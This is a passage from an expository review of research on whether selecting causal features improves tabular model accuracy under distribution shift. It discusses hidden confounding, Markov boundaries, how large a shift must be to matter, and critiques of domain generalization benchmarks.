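They call x the causal feature and the r's non-causal. Training uses s = 1. At s = 1 in the test, a model with all the features wins, and at s = −1, a model with x alone wins. The tipping point is easy to calculate if the features are independent with mean zero and variance 1 and the noise also has variance 1. With B as the sum of the squared b's, the mean squared errors are:

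- x alone: 1 + s²B
- all features: 1 + (1 − s)²B

The model with x alone does better whenever s is below one half, even if the unstable relation does not reverse. But if the formula is a structural assignment, the r's are also causes of y, and their effects change with s. In that case, the simulation shows that unstable features hurt performance whether or not they are causes.

Machlanski and colleagues defend the theorem, which Nastl and Hardt had not disputed. Both sides agree that the causal sets did not satisfy its assumptions. Their reply does not justify the practical advice to select causal features, because people who followed that advice carefully ended up with unstable features. Fixing this would require a better selection, and they do not identify one that beats the full feature set on these tasks. Their measure of stability also uses data from the test domains, which engineers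 would not have before deployment.

The results for random subsets are evidence against such a selection existing, at least in the smaller tasks. The task about lead exposure in children has seven features, so it has only 127 nonempty subsets. Five hundred random draws should cover nearly all of them, and none of the drawn subsets significantly outperformed the full set.

Invariance is a property of a set of features, so plots of single features cannot settle the question either. Suppose a target is the sum of two causes and noise. If the causes are correlated in one domain but not in another, the target's relation to either cause alone will change, even though the mechanism has not. A feature whose individual relation to the target shifts may therefore still belong to an invariant set.

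Sometimes the causal mechanism itself varies across settings, and correcting the labels would not make it stable. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists rarely expect causal relationships to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

The reply does support selecting features for their stability instead of their causal labels, as invariance tests do.

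### Hidden confounders and proxies

Machlanski and colleagues mention hidden confounding as a possible explanation, and it is the main explanation in *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025). In slides for the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, Reddy and colleagues cite that work as *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*.

They consider a hidden variable U that influences both a feature X and the target Y. As an illustration, suppose U is a state's economic policy and:

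- X := U + noise
- Y := X − 3U + noise

If U is constant within each state, Y rises by one unit for every unit of X within a state. But states with a high U have a high X and a low Y, so if U varies widely between states, a regression of Y on X in the pooled data gives a slope of almost −2. A model that uses only the true cause X then learns a relation with the wrong sign. Adding another feature that responds to U can correct this, just as X₃ supplied information about U in the bandit example.

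Reddy and colleagues tested whether such features help by reusing Nastl and Hardt's groups on TableShift data. The table shows average accuracy, first in the training domains and then in the new ones. Group DRO minimizes the error in the worst training group.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2 → 69.9% | 84.8 → 76.7% | 85.2 → 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 80.5 → 69.7% | 81.9 → 73.8% | 83.6 → 73.3% |
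| Group DRO | 80.9 → 69.6% | 83.8 → 73.5% | 78.4 → 72.3% |
| IRM | 67.9 → 61.2% | 68.2 → 63.0% | 71.2 → 64.9% |

The causal set was again the worst in new domains for every method in the table, but the neural network and Group DRO did slightly better there with the arguably causal features than with all features. Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random hyperparameter settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt compared tuned models. Poorly tuned models may perform worse with extra features, so whether it is best to use all features seems to depend partly on how well the learner handles them.

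The evidence that hidden confounding causes the pattern is weaker. Reddy and colleagues infer its presence from shifts in the features, the target and the relations between them, but other changes can produce the same shifts. For instance, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the relation between household income and receiving them varies by state. The researchers asked GPT-4o to suggest specific confounders.

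Some of their measurements also cannot be correct as stated. They measure how much the relation between features and target changes with I(Y; E | X), the information that the domain E adds about the target Y once the features X are known. This cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no target, but their estimate for diabetes is 2.13.

Their main formula has a related difficulty. It says that, under hidden confounding, the information a prediction contains about the target equals

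I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

where φ(X) is the learned representation and Ŷ the prediction. The researchers conclude that models should learn a separate relation for each environment. But for any prediction computed from φ(X), the same quantity equals I(φ(X); Y) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ). Both can be true only if the representation is as informative about the target without knowledge of the environment as with it. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer separate relations. The accuracy results and the example with a proxy do not depend on it.

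### When extra features hurt without a shift

Even if every relation is stable, irrelevant features can add noise to a model trained on limited data. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. The Markov boundary of a target is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting it. Under standard assumptions, this set consists of the target's direct causes, direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

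It is less obvious why the last group helps. Suppose diabetes and a salty diet both raise blood pressure. If a patient has high blood pressure but eats little salt, diabetes becomes a more likely explanation, so diet helps predict diabetes even if it has no influence on the disease. A model restricted to causes of diabetes would leave out both blood pressure and diet, which fits Nastl and Hardt's finding that adding effects improves accuracy.

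With unlimited data, the full feature set predicts as well as the boundary. With n records, p features and noise of variance σ², ordinary linear regression has an expected squared error of

σ² × (1 + p / (n − p − 1))

provided the p features include the boundary and the data are normally distributed. With 1,000 records and a boundary of 40 features, the error is 1.04σ². With 400 features, it is 1.67σ². For a table with 25 features and a boundary of 10, the two figures are 1.03σ² and 1.01σ², so removing the unnecessary features would hardly matter.

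Wan and colleagues tested this on 3,450 simulated tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 records each. Giving a model the true boundary instead of all features reduced the typical size of its errors by these median amounts:

| Model | Median reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% |
| Neural network | 24% |
| TabICL | 18% |
| TabPFN | 12% |
| XGBoost | 4% |
| Lasso | 2% |

TabICL and TabPFN are networks pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. XGBoost and the Lasso gain little from feature selection because they already select features as they learn. This helps explain why well-tuned tree ensembles could use all the features in Nastl and Hardt's study without harm.

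In practice, nobody knows the true boundary, so the researchers estimated it with three causal discovery algorithms. These took too long on the wide tables where the boundary helps most. On tables with 200 columns, ridge regression did better with the features chosen by one algorithm, Grow-Shrink, than with all features in 98.9 percent of tasks, but TabPFN did so in only 37.4 percent. With the features chosen by another, HITON-MB, TabPFN did better than with all features in at most 5 percent of tasks at every table size.

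The main reason is that leaving out a boundary feature does more harm than including a redundant one. A redundant feature adds some noise, which more data would reduce, but more data would not restore the information lost with a boundary feature. Wan and colleagues estimate that a selection must keep roughly 80 percent of the boundary for TabPFN to benefit. Nastl and Hardt's conservative causal sets leave out every doubtful feature, so their errors are mostly omissions of boundary features.

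These simulations use the same causal graph for training and testing, so they show when selecting features reduces the amount of data needed, but not whether it protects against distribution shift.

### How large the shift must be

The right set under a shift can lie between the causes and the full table. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example in which a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom looks different in a population with another skin tone. They reduce the example to a linear model:

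- Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise
- X₃ := Y + noise + shift
- X₄ := Y + noise

All the noise terms have variance 1. The shift in X₃ has size t, and the table gives the squared error in the new population. The two causes, X₁ and X₂, may also shift, but this does not affect the error of the models below.

| t | Causes only | Causes and X₄ | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
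| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

The full set's error is 1/3 + t²/9, which stays below the best invariant set's error until t exceeds √1.5, or about 1.22. Using the causes alone gives a lower error than the full set only when t exceeds √6, or about 2.45. The symptom, X₃, has a standard deviation of 2 in training, so it would have to shift by more than one standard deviation before keeping only the causes reduced the error.

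ICP does not solve the problem here. If the training domains differ only in X₁, it returns X₁ alone, and that model's error grows without limit as X₂ shifts.

A few labeled examples from the new population can help more. Kostin and colleagues train a model on each candidate set, then use the new examples to discard the models that do badly. The number of examples they need is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the good and bad models. A large shift widens this difference, so very few examples are enough to reject the full set. Near the crossover, the models are hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one adds little error. In simulations with medium-sized shifts, the procedure worked much better with eight examples than with four.

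They also tried the procedure on real gene activity data, predicting one gene's activity from that of nine others. ICP accepted no subset of the nine, so they had to start from all 512 subsets.

Some other studies report that causal ideas help on real data, though mostly when applied less strictly. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) predicted a measure of kidney function 24 hours ahead in hospitals outside the training data. Anchor regularization, with the source dataset as the anchor, reduced the squared error by about 1 percent in four datasets and 3 percent in a children's hospital.

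*CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features, but does not restrict the model to causes. On American census data, its models kept 91.4 to 95.2 percent of their original performance when the state or the year changed. A method guided by correlations did worse than the raw features in two of the three shifts.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports that a model trained on patients aged 75 or younger predicted well for older patients using only causal variables. A version that also received the other variables did even better, which agrees with Nastl and Hardt.

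### Whether benchmarks punish spurious features

A benchmark with mild shifts can't show the value of a method that protects against severe ones. *Spawrious* (2023) makes this point about DomainBed, arguing that all of DomainBed's datasets except Colored MNIST test generalization to new domains in general and do not focus on spurious correlations.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose a way to check whether a benchmark tests for reliance on spurious features. They compare many models' accuracy in the training domains with their accuracy in a new domain. If the models that do better in training also do better in the new domain, the benchmark shows "accuracy on the line". A benchmark that tests for reliance on spurious features should not show this pattern, because relying on them raises accuracy in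 the training domains and lowers it in the new one.

The skin cancer table illustrates the check. At t = 1, the three models rank as they did in training, so the comparison would favor the full model. At t = 3, the full model goes from best in training to worst in the new population. It relies on X₃ in both cases, but the harm from doing so is visible only under the larger shift.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line, so they conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for measuring the benefit of removing spurious correlations.

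An average can also hide harm to part of the test data. If a change to a model raises accuracy by 3 points on one half of the images and lowers it by 1 point on the other, overall accuracy rises by 1 point. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets in which higher accuracy in training went with lower accuracy in the new domain. They report finding such subsets, some of which contained more than half of the test data. Their method looks for examples with this pattern, so finding a few would prove little. The subsets' size and their recognizable themes are stronger evidence.

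Large pretrained models also complicate the comparison. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains within standard benchmarks are poorly separated. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, does well on these benchmarks without further training, possibly because its pretraining data included similar images.

Specialized methods can outperform pooling when researchers introduce a severe shift, but they may still perform poorly. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added spurious correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the test data. Domain generalization methods clearly beat pooling only when the added correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model trained on data without the correlation.

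This criticism of benchmarks explains why causal methods have not outperformed other methods on them, but it cannot show that they would do so in practice. A dataset counts as suitable only if relying on spurious features does harm there, so methods that avoid those features have an advantage by design. A company whose new customers differ only mildly from its old ones would learn more from the datasets this criticism rejects. The choice of benchmark depends on which shifts people expect, which the theory does not determine.

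Natural events would provide more informative evidence than planted correlations. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for datasets in which an event such as a pandemic changed the relations between variables. The COVID-19 X-ray networks failed at other hospitals, which shows that such harm does occur. Nastl and Hardt, who place the burden of proof on those who propose causal methods, suggest two other cases: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system. In both cases, the way hospitals treat patients or record their data could create a correlation that later no longer holds.
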